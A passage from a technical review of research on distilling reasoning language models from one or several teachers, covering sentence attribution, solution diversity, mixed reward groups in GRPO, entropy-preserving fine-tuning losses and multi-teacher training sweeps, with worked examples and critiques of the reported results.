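All of this assumes that the student keeps imitating its teacher on new problems. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* They had distilled students answer test questions, then measured how probable each sentence was under three models: the distilled student, the student before distillation, and the teacher. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so length alone doesn't lower it. All three models get the same preceding text, which the distilled student wrote.

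If the three probabilities are within 0.1 of each other, the sentence counts as shared. Otherwise, the program compares the teacher with the original student. If one gives the sentence a clearly higher probability, the sentence is attributed to that model. If neither does, the sentence counts as boosted, which usually means that both models could have written it but distillation made it more likely. With a threshold of 0.15 for a clear difference, some invented probabilities would give these labels:

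| Original student | Teacher | Distilled student | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | shared |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.80 | teacher |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 | student |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 | boosted |

Liu and colleagues applied the method to three published models on AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the students analysed the question and planned their work. They also dominated the output of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after about 4,000 tokens, roughly the longest text that its base model could handle.

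Distilled students write like their teachers on new problems, but much of the change comes from boosting what they could already do. Teacher sentences were more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Boosted sentences were more common in the incorrect answers of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, but in LIMO-v2, a 32-billion-parameter student, they were more common in the later stages of correct answers.

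The labels depend on which model the researcher names as the teacher. When Liu and colleagues took a student of DeepSeek-R1 and named GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher instead, teacher sentences became the rarest type. This is evidence that the method detects something specific to the real teacher, not just the style of any strong reasoning model.

LIMO-v2 was trained on 800 traces from more than one teacher. Liu and colleagues ran the analysis separately with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as the teacher. For each of the first 400 sentence positions, they subtracted the share of teacher sentences in incorrect answers from the share in correct answers, and added up the differences. On the science questions, the total was 9.41 for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.66 for QwQ-32B. On the AIME, it was 7.09 for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.88 for QwQ-32B. They tentatively suggest that DeepSeek-R1's traces were especially helpful for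 science.

Those totals are small when averaged over 400 positions. A total of 9.41 is an average difference of 2.4 percentage points, and the gap between the two teachers on science is less than half a point. The two runs also can't show which teacher a student's sentence came from, because a sentence would count as a teacher sentence in both runs if both teachers assign it high probability and the original student doesn't. To test whether a student has learned a mixture, a researcher would need to compare the teachers with each other on every sentence and check whether different attempts follow different teachers.

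### Narrower than what?

People who say that distillation narrows a student may be comparing the student with its base model or with a student of several teachers. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the first comparison in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. The distilled model had clearly higher pass@k and a higher branching factor, which is the number of tokens that make up the top 95% of the probability at each point in the text. Two other students that they fine-tuned on OpenThoughts traces also had higher branching factors than the base model.

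However, the distilled model's final answers were less diverse. This doesn't necessarily mean it had fewer ways of reaching an answer. Each AIME problem has only one correct answer, so a model that makes fewer kinds of mistakes will produce fewer different answers.

The distilled model also failed on some problems that the base model had solved at least once. Some of these losses may not be real, because the base model may have guessed the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even uniformly random guessing has a 47% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 640 attempts. Deng and colleagues checked a sample of outputs by hand and found valid reasoning behind most correct answers, but a single lucky guess is enough to count a problem as solved. Lucky guesses probably help the base model more, since its answers are more scattered, which makes the distilled model's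 lead in pass@k more convincing.

Matsutani and colleagues compared base models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 at three sizes. These are the average numbers of groups of similar answers per problem, before and after distillation:

| Model size | Answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | correct | 4.4 → 22.2 | 4.4 → 14.4 | 15.1 → 26.4 |
| 1.5B | incorrect | 88.2 → 82.2 | 97.1 → 67.2 | 52.3 → 36.1 |
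| 7B | correct | 7.3 → 39.1 | 3.6 → 16.3 | 19.9 → 23.8 |
| 7B | incorrect | 82.5 → 38.8 | 92.0 → 46.8 | 53.4 → 11.6 |
| 14B | correct | 7.5 → 38.5 | 6.7 → 21.2 | 32.8 → 24.1 |
| 14B | incorrect | 157.5 → 26.8 | 151.2 → 33.0 | 98.2 → 7.7 |

The number of correct groups rose in all nine comparisons but one, the 14B model on the AMC, and the total number of groups fell in all but the 1.5B model on the 2024 AIME. So the distilled models usually wrote fewer kinds of answer overall but more kinds of correct answer.

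Part of the rise in correct groups comes from higher accuracy, because a model with ten correct answers among its 256 samples can have at most ten correct groups. Counting the groups in equally large samples of correct answers would remove this effect. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base models reduced the number of correct groups, even though it raised their accuracy. The 7B model, for example, fell from 7.3 correct groups to 3.3 on the 2024 AIME.

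Matsutani and colleagues also compared individual steps. They turned every sentence into a vector, grouped the vectors into 2,000 clusters, and treated each answer as a path through the clusters. They ranked the clusters by how often a model's answers visited them. The frequency falls roughly exponentially with rank, so a single decay rate describes how strongly the model concentrates on a few kinds of step. On one AIME problem, the frequency fell tenfold every 24 ranks for the 1.5B base model, every 90 ranks after distillation, and every 12 ranks after reinforcement learning without distillation. Across problems, distillation cut the decay rate to about a third, while reinforcement learning raised it about 2.5 times.

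These figures don't show that the distilled model's attempts differ more from each other. Distillation made the answers much longer, and one long answer can visit many clusters, so a model that wrote the same long answer 256 times could still have a low decay rate. The models also came from different developers, and Matsutani and colleagues didn't control for their training data.

Neither group compared one teacher with several. In the example with three routes, a base model that always took route 1 would have an entropy of zero. Training on teacher A's traces would raise it to 0.47 bits, and training on both teachers' traces would raise it to 1.37 bits. Teacher A alone would therefore give the student a wider range of routes than its base model had, but a narrower range than both teachers would. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of teachers, but they took their main scores for those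 students after reinforcement learning. A higher score could reflect a wider range of routes before reinforcement learning, or better traces from some of the added teachers.

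## Why the range of solutions at the start affects reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from the approaches the student takes in its own attempts. The student learns about correctness only from problems where some of its attempts succeed and others fail, so a wider range of approaches can help by producing mixed results on more problems.

### The chance of a mixed group

Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt at a problem is correct, and suppose that the $G$ attempts in a group are independent. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Zhang and colleagues subtract both from 1 to get the chance of a mixed group:

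$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, the formula gives these values:

| Success rate $p$ | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% |

For very small $p$, the chance of a mixed group is roughly $Gp$, so a student that improves from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 gets almost ten times as many mixed groups from that problem. Improving from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the number by only about a tenth. A problem the student almost always solves produces as few mixed groups as one it almost never solves.

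Some mixed groups change the student more than others, but the differences are moderate. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 8 if four attempts are correct and to 5.3 if only one is. Counting mixed groups is therefore a reasonable but rough way to measure how much the student can learn from a set of problems.

Uniform groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward, are common. They made up 43–47% of all groups in three training runs by Zhou and colleagues, which used groups of eight. Most uniform groups were all incorrect at first, and all-correct groups became more common as the student improved. With ordinary rewards, the training system discarded uniform groups and sampled new ones until the batch was full, which took 908 generations per step. When a second language model ranked the attempts in uniform groups by the quality of their reasoning, the number of generations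 fell to 455 per step and the average benchmark score rose from 46.3 to 53.9. The second model had 685 billion parameters and the student had eight billion, so the rankings probably added knowledge that an answer check can't supply. The higher score therefore doesn't measure how much extra groups with mixed rewards would help.

### Equal accuracy, unequal learning

Consider two students that each get 25% of their attempts right on a pair of problems. The first solves problem 1 half the time and never solves problem 2. The second solves each problem a quarter of the time. With eight attempts per problem, the expected numbers of mixed groups are:

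| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Second student | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

The second student gets almost twice as many mixed groups as the first, with the same accuracy. The first can improve on problem 2 only if something it learns from other problems happens to help.

More generally, the student that succeeds equally often on every problem has the most mixed groups among students with the same average accuracy, because the formula is concave in $p$.

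Having several routes is one way to spread success across problems. Suppose route A always solves problem 1 and never problem 2, while route B does the reverse. A student that uses only route A has 50% accuracy and no mixed groups, so reinforcement learning can't improve it. A student that chooses between A and B with equal probability also has 50% accuracy, but it averages 1.98 mixed groups. GRPO can train it to use A on problem 1 and B on problem 2, raising its accuracy to 100%.

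Extra mixed groups are a good sign if they come from problems that the student used to fail every time, but not if they come from problems that it used to solve every time. For example, if route A solved both problems, a student that used only A would already be at 100%. Adding a useless route C, and choosing it half the time, would lower accuracy to 50% and raise the expected number of mixed groups from 0 to 1.98. Reinforcement learning would then have to remove C.

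A student can also have many mixed groups without having many routes. For example, a student that uses a single method and makes arithmetic errors in three quarters of its attempts would have 1.80 mixed groups, the same as the second student in the table. The number of mixed groups is evidence of how success is spread over problems, but only indirect evidence of how many routes the student has.

### What the students' attempts looked like before reinforcement learning

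Zhang and colleagues counted mixed groups for two copies of OLMo3-7B after fine-tuning. One copy had trained on 100,000 traces with diverse routes and the other on 100,000 with similar routes, with both sets chosen from the pool that twelve teachers wrote. Each copy made eight attempts at each of the same 64 mathematics problems, from the set that the students would later use for reinforcement learning.

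| Student | Mixed groups | Share of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| After diverse traces | 35 | 54.7% |
| Before fine-tuning | 33 | 51.6% |
| After similar traces | 30 | 46.9% |

The student trained on diverse traces had more mixed groups despite a slightly lower average success rate, which is consistent with the theory. But the difference is only five problems, or 7.8 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 8.8 points if the two sets of attempts are treated as independent samples. A paired test is fairer because both students attempted the same problems. Even in the best case, where exactly five problems differed and all five favored the diverse traces, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. The differences from the original model are two and three problems, far too few to show that diverse traces widen a student's range or that similar ones narrow it.

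The effect is also modest. If the same shares held for a full training step of 128 problems, one student would start with 70 mixed groups per step and the other with 60. If only the number of mixed groups mattered, the second student could make up the difference by training for 17% more steps. A lasting disadvantage would need another cause, such as a set of problems that the second student never solves and so never learns from directly.

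Zhang and colleagues also tested students fine-tuned on RLVE puzzles, using held-out questions. The student trained on diverse traces had more mixed groups and fewer groups in which every attempt failed. This was true with eight attempts per question and with 32, although the 32-attempt test also allowed answers twice as long. The drop in all-incorrect groups suggests that the extra mixed groups didn't come only from getting easy problems wrong.

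But a smaller share of all-incorrect groups means, by definition, a higher pass@k at the same number of attempts, so the student trained on diverse traces already had better coverage before reinforcement learning began. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a lead after reinforcement learning doesn't by itself mean that the student improved more during it. Part of the lead they report for diverse traces may have carried over from before reinforcement learning.

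They also suggest testing the role of mixed groups more directly by filtering or reweighting the groups so that both students train on the same number of mixed ones. If the gap disappeared, the number of mixed groups would explain it. If it remained, the cause would have to involve which problems produced the mixed groups or what the successful attempts contained.

### A simple model of coverage

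Zhang and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of how a wider range of reasoning could raise the success rate. For a given problem, let $M$ be the set of useful reasoning moves and $C$ the set of moves that the student can sample. The share of useful moves within the student's reach is

$$u = \frac{|C \cap M|}{|M|}$$

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p \approx \beta u$, where $u$ is the chance that a useful move is available and $\beta$ is the chance of completing the solution once it is, then the chance of solving the problem at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-\beta u)^k$.

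Suppose a problem has ten useful moves and $\beta$ is 0.25. A student that can sample four of the moves has a success rate of 0.10, and a student that can sample two has a success rate of 0.05. Their scores are as follows:

| Attempts | Four useful moves | Two useful moves | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| 8 | 57.0% | 33.7% | 23.3 |
| 13 | 74.6% | 48.7% | 25.9 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 3.6 |

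The gap grows with more attempts, peaks at 13 attempts and then shrinks as both students approach 100%. With eight attempts, the first student would have mixed groups 57% of the time and the second 34%. Increasing $p$ therefore raises both coverage and the number of mixed groups, as long as $p$ stays below one half.

The weak point is the assumption that a wider range of moves leads to a higher success rate. Zhang and colleagues say that they didn't measure this link, and it could easily fail. With $\beta$ held fixed, adding moves has no downside, but a real student has to divide its probability among all its possible moves. Suppose it chooses one at random and can finish the problem only if the move is useful. A student with four useful moves among 40 would choose a useful one 10% of the time, while a student with two among five would do so 40% of the time, so the narrower student would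 have the higher success rate. Diverse traces therefore help only if the moves they add are useful often enough to make up for the attempts they take away from the old ones.

One testable prediction of the model is that the gap between two students should be largest on problems near the limit of what they can solve, since both succeed on very easy problems and both fail on very hard ones. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at intermediate difficulty for Qwen3-4B-Base and in the easiest band for OLMo3-7B. They count both results in favor of the model because the limit depends on the student. But without separate measurements of each student's success rates, a peak at almost any difficulty could be interpreted as falling at the limit. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing students on problems with matched success rates, which would be a much better test.

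### Narrowing caused by the loss function

The way a student learns from the traces could also narrow its range of solutions, whatever the traces' source. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard fine-tuning loss makes the student overconfident and leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to try.

The test used 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Every student trained on the same solutions, so only the fine-tuning method varied. Adding a reward for token entropy didn't work well as a remedy. Token entropy is high when the student spreads its probability over several next tokens. A small reward barely changed the entropy, a large one pushed some predictions towards random choice, and an intermediate one didn't improve pass@32. The reward pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities, so it encourages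 alternatives to a correct number as well as to a plan.

CurioSFT uses a second copy of the student that changes more slowly. It raises the temperature to flatten the copy's predictions, and the loss pulls the student towards both these flatter predictions and the trace. If the copy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a temperature of 1.5 changes them to 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16. The order stays the same, so the student keeps alternatives that were already plausible. The method flattens uncertain predictions more than confident ones. Uncertainty tends to be high at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the reasoning may change direction, and low at names and numbers.

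After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.7% accuracy when it had first been trained with ordinary fine-tuning and 58.7% when it had been trained with CurioSFT. CurioSFT's lead was smaller on two other models, at 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Base (54.0% against 51.7%) and 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (37.1% against 35.1%). On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CurioSFT already led by 2.5 points before reinforcement learning, which is half of its final five-point lead.

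Wang, Gu and colleagues describe a rapid collapse in entropy during fine-tuning, but their table shows that ordinary fine-tuning left the student with about twice the entropy of the original model (0.31 against 0.15), and CurioSFT left it with 0.43. Any collapse must therefore be relative to an earlier point in fine-tuning. The increase over the original model is consistent with the higher branching factors that Deng and colleagues found in distilled models. It also suggests that CurioSFT helps by preserving more of the variety in the student's predictions during fine-tuning, not by preventing a fall below the original model.

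Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, found a clearer case of narrowing when they fine-tuned two models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of worked mathematics solutions much shorter than typical reasoning traces. Average pass@16 fell from 64.1% to 55.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 66.4% to 55.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 rose from 21.0% to 23.5%, so it became slightly more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 16 attempts. Qwen3-8B-Base's pass@1 also fell, from 29.9% to 23.2%, which looks more like a general loss of ability.

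Their remedy is to give each token in a solution a weight $m_t$:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In PriFT-prob, $m_t$ is the probability that the original model gave the token before fine-tuning. A token with a probability of 0.8 then counts 16 times as much as one with a probability of 0.05, so the student makes fewer large changes to fit steps it was very unlikely to generate. PriFT-mass instead drops a token if the original model placed more than half of its probability on more likely tokens, and it counts the remaining tokens equally. With PriFT-mass, pass@16 was 69.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 65.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

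An older method, DFT, also weights tokens by probability but uses the student's current predictions. This creates a feedback loop in which a likely token gets a large weight, training makes it more likely, and its weight grows further. After DFT, many of the student's predictions had almost no entropy, and its pass@k leveled off early as the number of attempts grew. With the same solutions and weighting rule, using the original model's probabilities instead of the student's current ones raised pass@16 from 53.9% to 68.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

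These experiments show that the loss can change a student's coverage a great deal even when the traces stay fixed. Neither group varied the source of the traces, so it could also matter. The two explanations are compatible, because an entropy-preserving loss helps the student keep alternatives it already has, while a wider set of traces can teach it new ones. An experiment that tested traces from one teacher and from several, each with an ordinary and an entropy-preserving loss, would show whether the benefits add up or whether either change makes the other unnecessary.

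### Predicting the result before running reinforcement learning

If a wide range of solutions helps reinforcement learning, some measure of diversity should predict the final score. Zhang and colleagues cite two papers for the finding that the diversity of a fine-tuned student's answers predicts its score after reinforcement learning better than the student's accuracy does. The papers are *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by Kang and colleagues (2025) and *Getting your LLMs ready for reinforcement learning with lightweight SFT* by Li and colleagues (2026).

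Wang, Gu and colleagues provide a useful check because they tested five fine-tuning methods on the same training data. GEM, PSFT and DFT are earlier alternatives to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | Token entropy | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
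| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

Here, accuracy before reinforcement learning predicted the final score better than entropy did. Its rank correlation with accuracy after reinforcement learning is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for entropy. Both have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the improvement during reinforcement learning. GEM had by far the highest entropy but finished third. With only five methods, these correlations are very uncertain, but they give no reason to prefer entropy.

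Accuracy was a poor guide in the experiments of Wang, Salzmann and colleagues on Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Method | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 42.7% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 67.6% |

DFT led ordinary fine-tuning by 13 points on pass@1 before reinforcement learning and trailed it by three points afterward, as one would expect if DFT had left the student with too few alternatives. But coverage didn't predict the outcome either. Ordinary fine-tuning had the lowest pass@16 before reinforcement learning and, by a small margin, the highest after it, so its apparent narrowing was reversible, at least for this model. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ordinary fine-tuning also gained the most but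 still finished at 61.6% on pass@16, compared with 67.2% for PriFT-mass.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues used DAPO for reinforcement learning, a variant of GRPO that normally filters out uniform groups. If they kept this filter and refilled the batches, every student trained on about the same number of mixed groups per step, so a shortage of mixed groups couldn't explain why DFT gained so little. The students could still have differed in which problems produced the mixed groups and in how many kinds of correct attempt those groups contained.

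Researchers disagree over predictors partly because they measure different things. Token entropy rises when a student model splits probability between "so" and "therefore", which doesn't help it solve problems. Pass@k counts only successes, but it can't distinguish a student with several good routes from one with a single unreliable route. Counting the distinct correct routes per problem would measure the range of solutions more directly, but it requires a reliable way to identify routes.

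### Does the variety survive?

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety even as it makes use of it. Suppose a student takes route A in a share $w$ of its attempts at a problem and route B in the rest, with success rates $a$ and $b$. In a large group, the average advantages for the two routes are

$$\bar{A}_A = \frac{(1-w)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{A}_B = -\frac{w(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the student uses both routes equally often and they succeed 60% and 40% of the time, the average advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Training makes A more common. By the time A accounts for 90% of attempts, the average advantage is only +0.04 for A but −0.36 for B. A route that works 40% of the time can therefore become rare simply because another works somewhat better.

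If the two routes are equally successful, neither has an advantage on average. Their shares of the student's attempts can still drift by chance, since a group of eight attempts may include only one or two that use the less common route. If the student stops using a route altogether, it can no longer be rewarded for that route.

Losing a route on one problem isn't necessarily harmful. In the earlier example, where route A solves only problem 1 and route B only problem 2, the best student always uses A on problem 1 and B on problem 2. As a student learned to do this, its attempts at each problem would become less varied, but its overall ability would rise and it would still have both routes.

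The same pressure applies to a student that has learned from several teachers. If one teacher's approach succeeds more often on the training problems, it will become more common. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so that teacher's phrasing will spread along with its method, even if the phrasing didn't contribute to the success. A student could therefore end up writing mostly like one teacher, but its range of solutions would narrow only if the other teachers' methods disappeared too. Zhang and colleagues don't report whose style their students used before and after reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how often this happens.

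They did measure wording after 75 steps of reinforcement learning on RLVE puzzles. These are the average bigram distances between correct answers to the same question:

| Student | Words compared | After diverse traces | After similar traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | first 128 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | first 512 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | first 128 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | first 512 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

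The choice of traces still affected the students' wording after reinforcement learning. For the first 128 words of Qwen3-4B's answers, the 95% interval for the relative difference is 14–19%. This interval accounts for the choice of test puzzles but not for variation between training runs, since there was only one run of each kind.

It is harder to say how much variety survived, because Zhang and colleagues didn't make the same measurement before reinforcement learning. A difference of 0.10 could be almost all of the original difference or a small part of it. The comparison also includes a question only if both students produced at least two correct answers of sufficient length, which for Qwen3-4B at 128 words left 861 of the 3,822 questions. This excludes any question that only one student could solve, where an additional route would matter most.

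Longer training might also shrink the difference. At 128 problems per step, 75 steps cover only 9,600 groups, whereas Misra and colleagues found nearly equal scores after 40,000 steps, on much easier problems. Measuring the variety of correct answers at several points in a long run would show whether the effect of the starting traces lasts or fades too slowly to see in 75 steps.

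## Experiments with one teacher and with several, followed by the same reinforcement learning

To test whether several teachers prepare a student better than one, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of teachers from one to twelve, kept the rest of the training the same, and scored the students after the same reinforcement learning. Students of several teachers nearly always scored higher than students of one, often by a wide margin. The reason is harder to determine, because the conditions differed in which teachers they included as well as how many.

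### The set-up

All the fine-tuning traces in these sweeps are solutions to RLVE puzzles, from either 16 or 399 puzzle generators. Within each comparison, the students start from the same Qwen3 model, train on equally many traces, go through the same reinforcement learning, and take the test at the same training step. The second stage always uses different problems from the first:

| Reinforcement learning on | Test | Students and teachers |
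|---|---|---|
| Enigmata, another collection of puzzles | Held-out Enigmata puzzles | 1.7B and 4B; one, six or twelve teachers |
| OMEGA's training set | OMEGA's compositional problems, which combine skills from the training problems | 1.7B; one to five teachers |
| reasoning-gym, a collection of generated tasks | The same OMEGA problems, plus four mathematics benchmarks | 1.7B; one to five teachers |
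| DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics problems | The same four benchmarks | 1.7B with one to five teachers; 4B with one or twelve |

The four benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 AIME (30 problems each), MATH-500 (500 problems) and Minerva (272 problems).

A condition with $d$ teachers uses the first $d$ models from a list in a fixed order. The first five are, in order, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 (both from the Qwen team), OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, and Olmo-3-7B-Think. The other seven are Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, the four DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B.

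### Puzzles

On Enigmata, the 4B student's pass@64 was about 18 points higher with twelve teachers than with one, whether the traces came from 16 puzzle generators or 399. Increasing the number of generators from 16 to 399 had a smaller effect, adding at most 6.4 points for a given number of teachers and less than half a point with twelve.

Another experiment also fixed the number of solutions per puzzle at twelve. The 1.7B student trained on solutions that came either all from one teacher or from twelve different teachers. The test had 125 new puzzles of the types used in reinforcement learning.

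| Fine-tuning | pass@64 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve teachers | 35.2% | 44 |
| One teacher | 28.0% | 35 |
| None | 12.8% | 16 |

Training on one teacher's traces before reinforcement learning let the student solve 19 more puzzles than reinforcement learning alone. Replacing eleven twelfths of those traces with other teachers' traces let it solve another nine. This sweep fits the theory best. The student sees different teachers solve the same puzzle, so it can't simply learn to imitate one teacher on some puzzles and another teacher on the rest.

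### OMEGA

On OMEGA's 265 compositional problems, after reinforcement learning on OMEGA's training set, pass@64 was as follows:

| | 16 generators | 399 generators |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 37.4% | 34.0% |
| Five teachers | 46.4% | 47.2% |
| Best number of teachers | 48.3% (two) | 50.9% (four) |

Every condition with two to five teachers outperformed training with one teacher, at all seven numbers of attempts from 1 to 64 and on both sets of puzzles. The average gain also grew with the number of attempts. With 399 generators, it rose from 3.2 points at pass@1 to 15.4 at pass@64, as one would expect if the extra teachers increased the number of problems the student could solve.

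The average gains also show that nearly all of the benefit came with the second teacher, and that the next three added little or nothing. With 16 generators, the average gain at pass@64 was 10.2 points and the largest, with two teachers, was 10.9, so the gains with three and four teachers must each have been about 10. With 399 generators, the average was 15.4 and the largest was 17.0. Given the five-teacher result, the gain with two teachers must have been at least 14.

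That could mean two teachers already supply most of the useful routes. It could also mean that the first teacher is a poor choice, or that the second is a good one.

After reinforcement learning on reasoning-gym, using several teachers again gave better results on OMEGA than using one in all 32 comparisons. Neither training stage had included any OMEGA problems.

### Mathematics

The largest single gain in the sweeps is on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues report these scores for the 4B student after puzzle traces and 200 steps of reinforcement learning on DAPO-Math-17k, with one teacher before each arrow and twelve after it:

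| Benchmark | pass@1, 16 generators | pass@1, 399 generators | pass@64, 16 generators | pass@64, 399 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 34% → 65% | 46% → 71% | 81% → 83% | 82% → 89% |
| Minerva | 14% → 27% | 17% → 31% | 54% → 65% | 53% → 61% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% → 22% | 16% → 19% | 43% → 50% | 47% → 53% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.5% → 17% | 11% → 19% | 43% → 53% | 40% → 53% |

Twelve teachers lead in every cell. At the five intermediate numbers of attempts, they trail only twice, both times on the 2025 AIME with 16 generators and by less than a point.

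On MATH-500 with 16 generators, pass@1 rose from 34.14% to 65.08%, but pass@64 rose by only about two points. The student of one teacher could solve most of these problems occasionally, and the student of twelve could do so far more reliably. A wider range of solution routes might produce this pattern on an easy benchmark, where both students approach the maximum within 64 attempts, but so would anything that caused a large share of one student's attempts to fail.

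After reinforcement learning on DAPO-Math-17k, the smaller student's pass@1 was higher with two to five teachers than with one in all 32 comparisons, by 12.8 points on average. At pass@64 the average gain was only 4.1 points, and the student of one teacher did better in four of the 32 comparisons. Two of those were on the 2025 AIME with 16 generators, where the student of one teacher solved two more problems than the student of two teachers and one more than the student of four. The other two were on MATH-500 with 399 generators, where the student of one teacher solved five more problems in one comparison and three more in the other.

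### More teachers are not steadily better

If each new teacher added useful routes, scores should rise with the number of teachers, or at least not fall. OMEGA's peaks at two and four teachers provide little evidence either way. With 16 generators, for example, the score with five teachers is five problems out of 265 lower than with two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

After reinforcement learning on reasoning-gym, mathematics scores were lower with five teachers than with two. Averaged over the four benchmarks and both sets of puzzles, pass@1 fell from 30.4% to 21.5% and pass@64 from 59.0% to 55.3%. Five teachers still beat one everywhere. But on Minerva with 16 generators, students with three and four teachers scored 1.8 and 3.3 points lower at pass@64 than the student with one.

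The theory allows for this, because a new teacher can make the mixture less varied or add reasoning routes that rarely work. The number of teachers is therefore a poor basis for choosing a training set, and some of the teachers on the list are probably much more useful than others.

### Who the single teacher was

In most of these comparisons, "one teacher" is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, because that model comes first on the list, and every condition with more teachers includes Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues summarise the sweeps as showing a benefit with "all else held equal", but their appendix acknowledges that the identity of the teachers changes along with the number. If the teachers contribute equally many traces, the training sets look like this:

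| Teachers | From DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | From the Qwen team's own models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 17% | 50% |
| 12 | 8% | 33% |

The values in the last column jump with the second teacher and have no clear trend after that, much like the OMEGA scores. The students are Qwen3 models too, so they might learn more easily from traces by their own family. The first teacher also started as a Qwen3 model, Qwen3-8B, but DeepSeek trained it on the output of DeepSeek-R1-0528, so it presumably writes more like that model.

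Other evidence suggests that the choice of teacher matters even when the candidates have similar scores. *Train4Merge* (2026) compares such teachers, some made by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning from the same starting model. In all three domains it covers, students learned more from the teachers made by reinforcement learning. The students wrote their own answers and the teachers supplied feedback, so this is a somewhat different kind of distillation. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) argues that training a model to solve hard problems from scratch doesn't match the job of explaining solutions to a student, and proposes training teachers directly for that job.

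Zhang and colleagues ran one comparison with a different single teacher, Qwen3-14B. They trained a 1.7B student on solutions from either that model or all twelve teachers, using the same puzzles and the same number of traces, and then applied reinforcement learning on Enigmata. Twelve teachers again led to higher pass@64, on both familiar and new types of puzzle. Qwen3-14B belongs to the student's model family and is larger than the usual single teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. On puzzles, then, the advantage of twelve teachers can't be due entirely to how well the teacher's family matches the student's, or to some peculiarity of the usual teacher.

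This doesn't settle the question for mathematics, where the gain was largest. Qwen3-14B is also only one alternative teacher, and the group of twelve includes three larger models with 32 billion parameters each. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a comparison of complete recipes, which doesn't isolate the effect of teacher size or the number of sources.

The missing experiment is to fine-tune a separate student on each teacher alone. If a mixture beat the average of those students, mixing would have helped. If it also beat the best of them, a developer who could find the best teacher would still do better to mix. For the sweeps with up to five teachers, this would take only four more students per set of puzzles. (Selecting varied solutions from a single teacher's output, which Zhang and colleagues also tried, avoids the problem altogether.)

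### The limit on answer length

In the mathematics tests, students could write at most 8,192 tokens per answer, and an answer cut off before the result counted as wrong. If the first teacher writes long traces and its student copies the habit, many of the student's attempts could fail for that reason alone. This would explain why the student's pass@1 dropped sharply on MATH-500 while its pass@64 dropped much less, since a few of the 64 attempts would probably be short enough.

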